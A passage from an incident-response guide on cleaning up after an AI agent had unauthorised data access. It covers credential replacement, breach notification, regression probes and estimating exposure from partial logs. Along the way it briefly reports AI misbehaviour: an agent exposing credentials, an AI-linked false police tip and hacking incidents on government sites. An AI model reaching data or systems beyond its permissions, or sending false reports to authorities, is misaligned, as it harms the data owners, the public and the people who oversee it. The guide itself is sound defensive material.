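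4. Replace credentials. This means the agent's own, and also any password or key in the data it could read. The leaked credentials in the PyPI case show how one exposed system can open another. Replace them after closing the access, or the new ones will be exposed as well.

5. Decide on notification. The data owner and a lawyer should make this decision, since it depends on contracts, on the kind of data and on the country. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anybody at risk. Delay is costly in itself. The false tip reached the Philadelphia police on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard in the week of 5 October. They called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports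 new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. US officials said that same week that AI companies must now notify affected parties about security incidents involving their models.

6. Add a probe. Write a request that would have succeeded while the access was open and must fail from now on, and add it to the ones that run when the agent starts. For the support agent, that is a search for the planted customer on another desk. A probe for a known fault may do nothing against the next one. Anthropic's new blocking measures stopped every case in its October report when the company tested them, but the company also concedes that its earlier testing had not anticipated the hacking incidents.

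### When there are no logs

Without logs, nobody can rule out that the agent read the data, so the only safe assumption is that it read everything it could reach while the access was open. If nobody knows when the access opened, the assumed period starts on the last date a probe or review confirmed that the system blocked it.

Partial logs need similar care. Some systems keep only a sample of requests. If a log keeps a random share s of them, and the agent made n unauthorised requests, the chance that none of them appears is

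(1 − s)ⁿ

With a 10% sample and five requests, the log would show nothing 59% of the time.

Other records can help establish what data the agent fetched or used. The model provider's bill, the agent's replies to customers and the contents of its memory can each prove that it used the data, though finding no sign of use there proves little. Network records can set an upper limit on how much it fetched. Suppose the warehouse sent the agent 3 megabytes over the weekend, and each customer's record is 2 kilobytes. Unless the connection compresses data, the agent fetched at most about 1,500 customer records, not all 200,000.

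The file should then state "used", "not used" or "unknown", and "not used" requires complete logs for every route over the whole period. If the exposed data was a price list, "unknown" is an acceptable final answer. If it was payroll or medical records, the data owner should decide on notification as though the agent had read them, even though some of the people notified will not have had their records read. The agent should stay paused until logging is on, because otherwise the next finding will be just as uncertain.
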